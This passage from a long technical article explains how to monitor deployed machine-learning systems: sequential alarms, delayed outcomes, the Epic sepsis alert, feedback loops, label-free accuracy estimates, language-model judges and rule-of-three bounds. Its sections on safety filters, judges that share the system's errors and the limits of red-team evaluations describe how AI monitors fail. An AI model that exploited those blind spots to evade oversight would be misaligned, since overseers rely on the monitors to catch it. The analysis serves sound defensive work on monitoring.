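The guarantee is described as assumption-free because it makes no assumption about how the data shift or how good the predictions are. But it requires the labelled and unlabelled cases in each period to come from the same population. If reviewers label only the requests that users complained about, the correction will reflect those requests rather than ordinary traffic, and the guarantee will no longer apply.

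In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. One task was to monitor an image classifier as the photographs became gradually noisier. The other was to monitor a small language model as it answered questions. From step 200, the researchers introduced questions it could not answer correctly.

| Task | Error rate exceeds the limit | Alarm using true and predicted outcomes | Alarm using true outcomes only |
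|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The predictions therefore shortened the delay by about 20% in the image task and 12% in the question task. A method that used no true outcomes raised no alarm on the photographs during the experiment. Better predictions shortened the delay more. When the researchers adjusted η over time, the average alarm on the question task came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

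These gains are modest, and the experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a safety monitor. Poor predictions can also slow detection. With η = 1, a single estimate can fall between −1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, so the bounds have to be wider. Zhang and colleagues show that the method gives an earlier alarm only if the predictions reduce random variation enough to offset the wider range.

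### Outcomes that arrive late

Some outcomes take weeks to appear. If a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, the hospital must wait the full 30 days to confirm that a patient has not returned. Suppose the hospital discharges 50 patients a day and needs 700 outcomes to detect a rise in errors. It needs 14 days to discharge that many patients and up to 30 more to learn the last outcomes. By then it will have discharged up to 2,200 patients while using the faulty model.

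The guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule still holds when outcomes arrive in delayed batches. But staff learn of a return on day 3 as soon as it happens, while they have to wait until after day 30 to confirm that a patient did not return. If they enter each outcome as soon as they learn it, the outcomes for recent patients whom the model rated as low-risk will include its mistakes but none of its successes. The error rate will then appear to rise even if nothing has changed. The hospital can avoid this by waiting the full 30 days before entering any patient's outcome.

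### The Epic Sepsis Model since 2021

Hospitals can usually tell within days of a sepsis alert whether the patient had sepsis, but they disagree about how to define it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's alert on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The alert's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold, only 12% of its warnings were correct.

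Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when. He considered these codes too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. An operator whose definition differs from the developer's may therefore find a large gap between measured and claimed accuracy on the first day, before anything has drifted.

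Later tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in the studies that Tuttle and colleagues cite. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

The second version is a clear improvement on the first. In a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, it had the higher AUC at all four health systems (0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84). But most of its warnings were still false, since only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis at thresholds that caught 60% of cases. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the second version, while more than 100 still used the first.

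### How an alert changes its own record

A sepsis alert is supposed to change what happens to patients, which makes its accuracy hard to measure. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses the example of TREWS, another sepsis alert. It estimates the probability that a patient will develop septic shock, a dangerous stage of sepsis, if given only standard care. Research cited in the paper found that the alert led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths in hospital.

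Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would go into septic shock without extra treatment. Doctors respond quickly and prevent 20 of those cases, so the records show 10 correct warnings and 90 apparently false ones. The alert's *positive predictive value*, the share of its warnings that prove correct, seems to have fallen from 30% to 10%, although the model predicts as well as before. A CUSUM chart of false warnings could raise an alarm because the hospital has become better at treating sepsis.

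The same process can hide real failures. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers the *negative predictive value*, the share of patients rated low-risk who stay well. If doctors tend to treat high-risk patients, untreated patients are healthier than average, so the negative predictive value measured among them is too high. The hospital may then take longer to notice that the model has begun to miss cases.

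An alert can affect the diagnosis used to judge whether it was correct. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, a patient counts as a sepsis case only if clinicians have ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, and if the patient also has organ dysfunction for some other reason, the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy estimate for the second version. They consider a large effect unlikely because the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using the first version.

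These biases can also grow or shrink over time. The research on TREWS found that clinicians' earlier experience with the alert affected how likely they were to respond to it. If clinicians come to trust an alert and treat more of the patients it flags, its apparent accuracy will change even if the model and the patients stay the same.

### Designs that separate the alert from its effects

The simplest design is to run the model silently, so that clinicians never see its scores and the alert cannot affect patients' care. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with the second version of the Epic alert at nine hospitals, covering 198,494 encounters over about five and a half months. They calculated the AUC for each week and found no drift. The AUC did depend on the definition of sepsis, ranging from 0.85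 under a public-health definition to 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting.

Clinicians' judgement still affects the results when a model runs silently. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a lactate test, a blood test often used when they suspect sepsis, the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This suggests that some of the model's apparent skill came from patients doctors were already worried about. However, excluding scores from after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under that definition.

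A hospital can easily run a model silently before launch, but doing so afterwards is harder. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently at the same time, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Another design assigns treatment partly at random, with known probabilities. Feng and colleagues describe this for a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital, where the treatment is a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. Suppose the model flags 100 similar patients, and the hospital randomly gives 80 of them an appointment. Six of the other 20 return to hospital. Each patient without an appointment had a 20% chance of being in that group, so each counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 patients. An estimated 30 of the 100 would therefore have returned without an appointment. This estimate doesn't depend on how the appointments affected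 the 80 patients who had them. The hospital can feed these weighted results into a CUSUM chart.

Random assignment is reasonable for a follow-up appointment of uncertain benefit, but it would be hard to justify withholding antibiotics from patients who probably have sepsis. Feng and colleagues suggest studying *encouragement designs*, in which the hospital randomises whether the doctor is prompted to treat and the doctor still makes the decision.

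Without randomisation, a hospital can estimate each patient's chance of treatment from its records and use that estimate in the weights. It must first collect data to learn how doctors respond to the model. The method also requires that the records include everything that affects both treatment and outcome, which nobody can verify, and that every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated. This last requirement is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because doctors may then treat almost everyone it flags.

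Feng and colleagues' third approach does not use weights. The model predicts each patient's risk under each treatment, and the hospital compares the prediction for the treatment the patient received with the actual outcome. The hospital raises an alarm if the predictions become overconfident in any of several patient groups. The approach still requires complete records if treatment is not random, and its score is harder to interpret than a positive predictive value.

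A comparison of these approaches used 12 simulated scenarios, each with a sudden change at the 500th patient. Each method's false-alarm rate was limited to 10% over 4,000 patients. Monitoring the raw predictive values gave erratic results. It was the fastest method when the change affected all patients, partly because the positive predictive value had already fallen when the hospital started using the model, but it was among the slowest in some other scenarios. Among the methods that corrected for treatment, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Random assignment helped only when the change affected patients who received the less common treatment. The simulated doctors closely followed the model's advice, so a hospital would need to repeat the comparison with its own treatment patterns.

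### The FDA's request for methods

Several of Feng's co-authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices that use AI. On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how these devices perform in use, with comments due by December 1, 2025. It wanted to know how people identify and manage "performance drift", including changes in inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The request followed a November 2024 meeting of an advisory committee on digital health, according to an FDA announcement.

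In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists topics including performance measures, sources of data after a product goes on sale, and how people interact with the AI. The FDA also asked what should trigger an investigation and how organisations should respond. A chart of confirmed outcomes could provide such a trigger before anyone files an adverse-event report, but only if the manufacturer or hospital has agreed on a tolerance and a false-alarm rate in advance. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* sets neither, and it is for discussion only, not draft or final guidance.

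## Estimating performance when outcomes are not known

Several methods use only recent cases and the model's answers to estimate accuracy or detect a drop in it. Each relies on an assumption about how the cases have changed, which the operator cannot fully check without outcomes.

### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

Suppose a simple filter blocks every request that names a hazardous chemical. Its developers test it on 1,000 labelled requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Such a chemical appears in 80 of the dangerous requests and 90 of the harmless ones, so the filter blocks 170 requests, 90 of them wrongly, and misses 20 dangerous ones.

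Some months later, 310 of every 1,000 requests name a chemical, and nobody has labelled any of them. One explanation is covariate shift, in which people mention chemicals more often but a request that names one is no more likely to be dangerous than before. Another is label shift, in which the share of dangerous requests has risen from 10% to 30% and 80% of dangerous requests still name a chemical.

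| Per 1,000 requests | Blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 170 | 20 | 90 | 11% |
| Now, if covariate shift | 310 | 17 | 164 | 18% |
| Now, if label shift | 310 | 60 | 70 | 13% |

In both cases, the operator sees that 310 requests name a chemical and that the filter blocks them, but the filter misses more than three times as many dangerous requests under label shift. If concept shift is also possible, the 690 requests that the filter passes could all be harmless or all be dangerous.

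Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones determine accuracy on the new cases only if a further assumption leaves just one possible relation between inputs and correct answers. They also give an example in which any method that is right under covariate shift must be wrong under label shift. Collecting more unlabelled data does not help because, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, extra cases describe the inputs more precisely but cannot show which labelling rule applies to them.

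### Estimates from the model's confidence

A classifier usually gives a probability to each possible answer, and the highest probability is its *confidence*. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on new cases. This estimate is correct if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that it is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level.

Garg and colleagues propose counting cases above a threshold instead. The operator uses labelled original cases to find a threshold t such that

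share of original cases with confidence below t = error rate on original cases

The estimated error rate on new cases is then the share of them with confidence below t.

For example, suppose a model was right on 90% of its original cases, and 90% of those cases had a confidence above 0.75. After a shift, the model gives ten new cases these confidences:

0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.73, 0.70, 0.60

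The average is 0.83, so the first method estimates an accuracy of 83%. Seven of the ten exceed 0.75, so the second estimates 70%. If reviewers later find that only six answers were right, the first estimate was 23 percentage points too high and the second was 10 points too high. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but the same proportions in 10,000 cases would show that the model had become overconfident.

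Developers can correct overconfidence on the original data by adjusting the predicted probabilities until they match the labels. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) points out that such corrections assume the old and new cases have the same distribution, which is no longer true after a shift. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses a related method and warns that the method may underestimate a change in performance under concept drift.

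Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text datasets. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The last two rows are for datasets of object photographs. The new photographs show the same subtypes of each object as the training set in one row, and different subtypes in the other.

| New cases | Average confidence, uncorrected | Average confidence, corrected on original data | Share above threshold, corrected on original data |
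|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Objects of familiar subtypes | 26.4 | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| Objects of unfamiliar subtypes | 41.7 | 29.9 | 20.1 |

The threshold method is clearly the better of the two. But its error is largest on unfamiliar subtypes, and new kinds of case are a main reason for monitoring.

Estimating rare misses requires much better calibration. An operator could estimate misses by adding up the danger probabilities of all the requests that the filter passes. The invented chatbot filter passes about 999,000 requests a day, 10 of them dangerous, so the correct average probability is 0.001%. If the filter's probabilities average 0.002%, the estimate doubles to 20 misses. If the filter assigns near-zero probabilities to a new kind of dangerous request, those requests add almost nothing to the estimate.

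### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to compare the answers of several models. Training makes the models give similar answers on familiar cases, but they may still differ on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement on new cases can be a sign of errors.

In the simplest version, developers train two models on the same examples with different random settings, and use the rate at which they disagree as an estimate of the error rate. For a yes-or-no question, suppose each model is wrong on a share e of cases and both are wrong on a share s. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

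disagreement rate = 2 × (e − s)

This equals e only if the models share exactly half of their errors (s = e/2). If each is wrong on 10% of cases and they share no errors, they disagree on 20%. If they share every error, they never disagree and the estimated error rate is zero.

In the tests by Garg and colleagues, this estimate differed from the true accuracy by 6.2 points on the ImageNet photographs, 17.9 on the Amazon reviews and 29.6 on the unfamiliar subtypes. On the reviews, it was much less accurate than averaging one model's confidence.

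### D3M

Nguyen and colleagues designed a more elaborate method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), to raise an alarm when a shift makes the model worse and to stay silent when it does not. It has three stages:

1. *Train.* Developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The average prediction becomes the deployed model's answer.
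2. *Calibrate.* They draw a batch of original cases that the model has not seen, without using the labels. From the range of scores, they sample 5,000 alternative sets of answers, and record the largest share of cases on which any set differs from the deployed model. They repeat this with 1,000 batches.
3. *Deploy.* The operator computes the same maximum for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values. This corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 10%.

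Suppose that 90% of the maximums recorded for batches of 50 cases are below 0.30. A new batch has a maximum of 0.42 because one set of alternative answers differs on 21 of the 50 cases, so the batch triggers an alarm. The operator does not need the training data at this stage, which is useful if privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping it.

Nguyen and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms during harmless shifts, for an idealised version of D3M and yes-or-no classification:

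false-alarm rate ≤ α + (1 − α) × O(exp(−nε₀² + d))

Here α is the chosen false-alarm rate, n is the number of labelled training cases, ε₀ is a margin for the gap between measured and true error, and d describes how flexible the class of models is. The O means "up to a constant factor". The limit holds for any number of new cases.

The guarantee usually puts no limit on the false-alarm rate for large neural networks. With 50,000 training cases and a generous margin of 10 percentage points, nε₀² is 500, so the second term is small only if d is well below 500, and large networks usually have a far larger d. The formula is more informative for simple models with few inputs. The proof also defines a harmless shift as one in which no alternative model with a low error on the original data disagrees with the deployed model more on the new data than on the original data. This matches the ordinary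 meaning, that accuracy has not fallen, only under further conditions, including that the correct answer to each input stays the same.

The theory also implies that D3M will probably miss some harmful shifts. If the deployed model is poorly trained, the alternatives may already disagree with it so much on the original data that the maximum disagreement does not rise on new data. The chance of an alarm is then of the same order as the false-alarm rate, however many cases the operator collects. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

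Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same three public datasets used for the input tests. For heart disease, they trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

| Cases in each batch | Heart-disease records | Newly collected photographs | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
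| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 50 cases, a rival method called Detectron detected 82%, 83% and 96% of these shifts. Detectron requires the original training data and further training during deployment. D3M needs neither, but it is somewhat less sensitive. It is also less consistent. On the heart records with 50 cases, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs.

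These detection rates are probably higher than an operator would get. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected these same shifts, and an operator cannot do that for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with false-alarm rates below 10% on unchanged data, and left the other runs out of the averages. An operator could do the same, since this requires only unchanged data, but would probably have to discard some monitors.

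The fourth dataset was the hospital records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. D3M had raised few false alarms on these records when the patients changed in ways that did not reduce the model's performance. The researchers then tested a harmful change by training the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and adding a growing share of patients over 85. The model's performance fell, and D3M raised alarms about as reliably as the best competing methods. This was an easy test, because age is one of the inputs and every method they tried detected the change.

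D3M cannot detect the disclosed software flaw. Its alternative answers all come from the old labels, which mark questions about the flaw as harmless, so those answers will keep matching the filter's.

### Changes in what drives the outputs

*Feature attribution* scores each input by how much it raised or lowered a particular prediction. Mougan Navarro proposes comparing the attributions on training data with those on new data, and calls a difference between them *explanation shift*.

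Suppose a risk score adds 3 points for each degree of temperature above the average and 0.1 points for each year of age above the average, and ignores body weight. If new patients are 10 years older on average, the average attribution for age rises by 1 point. If they are heavier, no attribution changes, although a test on the inputs would raise an alarm. The operator can train a classifier to tell old attributions from new ones, as with raw inputs, and then check which features the classifier relied on.

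Mougan Navarro reports that this is more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than tests that compare distributions directly. But a change in behaviour may be harmless. The older patients may really be at higher risk, so their higher scores may be correct. Two contributions can also change in opposite directions and leave every prediction unchanged.

Attributions depend only on the inputs and the model, so they stay the same if only the correct answers change. They are mainly useful for diagnosis, since they can help staff find the feature responsible for a known drop in performance.

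### Language models as judges

An operator can also use a large language model to label the cases. Such a model, called a *judge*, may have knowledge that the monitored system lacks, and it can label far more cases than people can.

The image-sharing company Pinterest has used a language-model judge in daily monitoring for more than a year to measure the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The judge receives the image, its text and a written policy, and returns a label with a short reason. Its accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' in relative terms, so if the reviewers were right 90% of the time, the judge would be right at least 87% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations found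 with the share of flagged items that are violations, was within about 0.5% of theirs. These are the company's own figures, and it keeps the absolute values confidential.

Similar overall accuracy is not enough when violations are rare. If θ is the true share of violations, r the share of them that the judge finds, and f the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags, then

measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

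With θ = 0.1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the measured share is 0.19%, almost double the truth. Dobi and colleagues can correct for this by solving the equation for θ:

θ = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

They apply the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect.

The correction would not make an estimate of the chatbot filter's misses reliable. Suppose a judge with the same r and f reads the 999,000 requests that the filter passes each day. It flags 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, or 1,008 in all. If the misses double to 20, the total rises only to 1,017. If f rises instead from 0.10% to 0.11%, the total rises to about 1,108, and an operator who still uses the old f will calculate about 121 misses instead of 10. People would have to label about 380,000 harmless requests to measure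 f to within 0.01 percentage points.

Other judges have had much larger errors. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used gpt-5-mini to identify hate speech, and it agreed with human labels on 86.4% of one set and 87.6% of another. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge rated 44% of 120 answers to clinical questions as unsafe, while human reviewers, by majority vote, rated eight (6.7%) unsafe. The judge flagged all eight, a small sample, but only 15% of its warnings were correct. A hospital could use such a judge to select answers for people to read, but not to measure the rate of unsafe answers.

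### Errors that the judge shares with the system

A judge's false alarms waste time, but people can find them by reading what it flags. Mistakes that the judge shares with the system are more dangerous because nobody has a reason to look at them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. The study compared 71 models in pairs on one set of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that graded others against its own answers overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It overrated models from its own company the most.

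Suppose the filter blocks 990 dangerous requests in a day and misses 10, and a judge recognises all 990 of the blocked requests but only 2 of the missed ones. If the operator tests the judge on all 1,000 requests, the judge finds 992, or 99.2%. The operator may then conclude that the filter misses about two requests a day, when it misses ten. To estimate the filter's misses, the operator needs the judge's success rate on the requests the filter missed, which is 20%.

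Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found shared errors among leading models from different companies. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and identify shared mistakes.

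Many users of judges skip this step. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most systems either treat the judge's output as the truth or correct it by rules of thumb. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that in the 36 healthcare studies where people checked the judge, the median number of people was three. The review recommends testing the judge regularly on fixed cases with known answers and investigating any change of more than 5%. This would reveal a change in the judge, such as a faulty update, but not its mistakes on new kinds of cases.

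### The need for some confirmed outcomes

An operator can rely on these methods only under the following conditions.

| Method | Condition |
|---|---|
| Confidence | The model's confidence has the same relation to its accuracy on new cases as on old ones |
| Disagreement | The correct answers follow the same rule as before, and the models do not all make the same new mistakes |
| Attribution | Harmful changes alter how the model uses its inputs |
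| Language-model judge | The operator knows the judge's error rates on current cases, including those that the system gets wrong |

Recent labels are the only direct evidence of whether a condition still holds, and a small sample can be enough. Suppose a confidence-based method estimates 95% accuracy, but reviewers find 12 errors in 100 randomly chosen cases. The estimate is almost certainly too high, because a model with 95% accuracy would make 12 or more errors in fewer than 1% of such samples. An operator who uses a judge can also use the labels to remove the judge's average bias, as prediction-powered monitoring does.

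The sample has to include cases that the system classified as safe. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. Because hospitals could no longer routinely compare its reports with a radiologist's, the article suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal. Pinterest similarly has people review a random part of each day's sample, and it also retests its judge on refreshed sets of expert labels.

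Small random samples can reveal a large fall in accuracy but very few rare misses. If reviewers read 100 of the requests that the chatbot filter passes in a day, they have about a 0.1% chance of seeing any of its 10 misses.

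## How much failure-free operation shows a low failure rate

Suppose that each day for 30 days, reviewers read 100 of the requests that the chatbot filter passes and find nothing dangerous. The observed miss rate is zero, even though the filter misses 10 dangerous requests a day. A record without failures only sets an upper limit on the true rate, and that limit depends on how many cases are checked.

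### The rule of three

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of independent cases. Each case has a chance of 1 − p of not failing, so the chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. For the 3,000 requests that the reviewers read, the bound is 0.1%. Since the filter passes about 999,000 requests a day, finding no misses among those 3,000 is consistent with as many as 999 misses a day.

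*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

If failures do occur, the operator finds the expected number of failures, μ, that would give a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. For one failure, the equation is e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05, which gives μ = 4.74. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* lists these values and gives a general formula, in which μ for c failures is half the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2(c + 1) degrees of freedom.

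| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Bound after 3,000 cases | Cases needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ n | 0.10% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ n | 0.16% | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ n | 0.21% | 63,000 |
| 10 | 16.96 ÷ n | 0.57% | 169,600 |

One failure therefore raises the required exposure by 58%. An operator who ignores everything up to the last failure and applies 3/n to the clean run since then gets a false bound. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases on average, about 5% of the gaps between failures are longer than 3,000 cases. Among 20 gaps, there is a 64% chance that at least one is that long.

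To have a good chance of passing, a system also needs a true failure rate well below the one the test is meant to demonstrate. Suppose the test requires 30,000 cases without a failure, to show a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. A system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 has only a 22% chance of passing. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to tests in which people try to get harmful answers from AI models. Bounding the rate of harmful answers at 1% takes 299 clean trials, meaning trials with no harmful answer. The 520 test prompts in AdvBench are enough for that, but far too few for rarer harms. A model that gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of a clean result on all 520, and a model with half that rate has a 77% chance, so a clean result does little to distinguish them.

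### Conditions for using the rule

The rule is valid only if the cases are independent and representative of later use, the failure rate is constant, and no failure goes unrecognised.

Cases are independent if a failure in one does not change the chance of a failure in another. Repeated attempts at the same task do not meet this condition. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts per task, according to its Gemini report. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula.

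If the failure rate varies, the bound applies to its average over the record. A driverless car that had no failures in summer may fail more often in winter. The bound is also weaker for conditions that are rare in the record. If only 5% of a million failure-free miles were in snow, the bound for driving in snow is 3 ÷ 50,000 per mile, 20 times the bound for all miles. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the reliability of software always depends on where people use it. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

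Failures that nobody recognises make a system look more reliable than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers recognise each failure with probability r, a record with no recognised failures gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ (r × n) on the failure rate. With the language-model judge that recognised only 20% of the filter's misses, the bound would be 15/n.

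Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that first appear after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they advise companies to calculate the frequency of such a side effect by applying the rule of three to the trials in which it did not occur, rather than by using voluntary reports from doctors and patients. Because the rule gives an upper bound and not an estimate, it can make a rare side effect look more common than it is.

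### Testing for one failure in ten billion hours

The rule is manageable for rates of 1 in 1,000, but aviation needs much lower rates. An often quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

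*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. Its example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, so the average time to failure is 10 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or 10 billion hours. Testing several copies at once divides the elapsed testing time by the number of copies. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to the same system.

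| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure | Failure-free time needed for a 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than 10 copies, since the systems they had in mind were very expensive.

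They found an exception for systems that make decisions rarely but run quickly in a test. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But somebody would also have to determine whether each of the test's about 420 million answers was right.

### Why bug fixes do not rescue the estimate

After a program fails, developers usually fix the bug and carry on testing, so the failure rate should fall over time. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to predict the rate after further fixes.

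Butler and Finelli fitted a curve of failure rate against bugs removed, using data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In program A1, 98% of inputs caused a failure after testers removed one bug, and 0.077% did after they removed six. The fitted curve implies that each fix cuts the failure rate to about a quarter. A control system that handles 10 inputs a second receives 360,000 in 10 hours, so the requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over that period becomes 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On this curve, testers would meet the requirement after removing 23 bugs.

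The last bug would be hard to find because it would cause a failure only about once in 107 trillion inputs. At 10 inputs a second, testers would wait an average of 340,000 years to see it. For the six programs, this wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The calculation also assumes that a curve fitted to six points still holds at a failure rate hundreds of billions of times lower than any in the data, which nobody could check without running the long test.

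Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After each failure, a growth model estimated the average time to the next one.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. This is probably because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

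A fix can also introduce a new fault, which could be arbitrarily worse than the old one. Most growth models assume that fixes work, or that bad ones average out. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this assumption is unacceptable for a safety-critical system. They see only one way to gain confidence in a fix, which is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. In some large systems with a long history of fixes, another fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

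This matters at least as much for learned systems, because retraining a model to correct one kind of mistake changes many of its parameters at once, which can affect its answers to unrelated cases. The old record provides no evidence about how much of it still applies after an update, so that has to be judged from the update itself.

Failure-free operation supports only a modest prediction, even if nobody changes the program. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if we know only that a program has run for t hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. Showing a median time to failure of a billion hours would therefore require a billion failure-free hours, although Bayesian methods can take account of other evidence.

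### Why backup versions do not rescue it either

Another way to avoid long tests is to combine several less reliable programs. Suppose three teams each write a version, and the system follows the majority. The system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the system fails on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure per 100 million hours. Testers could then infer this rate from a feasible test of each version.

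Butler and Finelli show that unless we assume the versions fail independently, the hourly failure probability could be anything from zero to about 1%. Testing that assumption directly takes almost as long as testing the whole system. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

The available experiments suggest that different systems do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version. Kim and colleagues found that language models share errors too.

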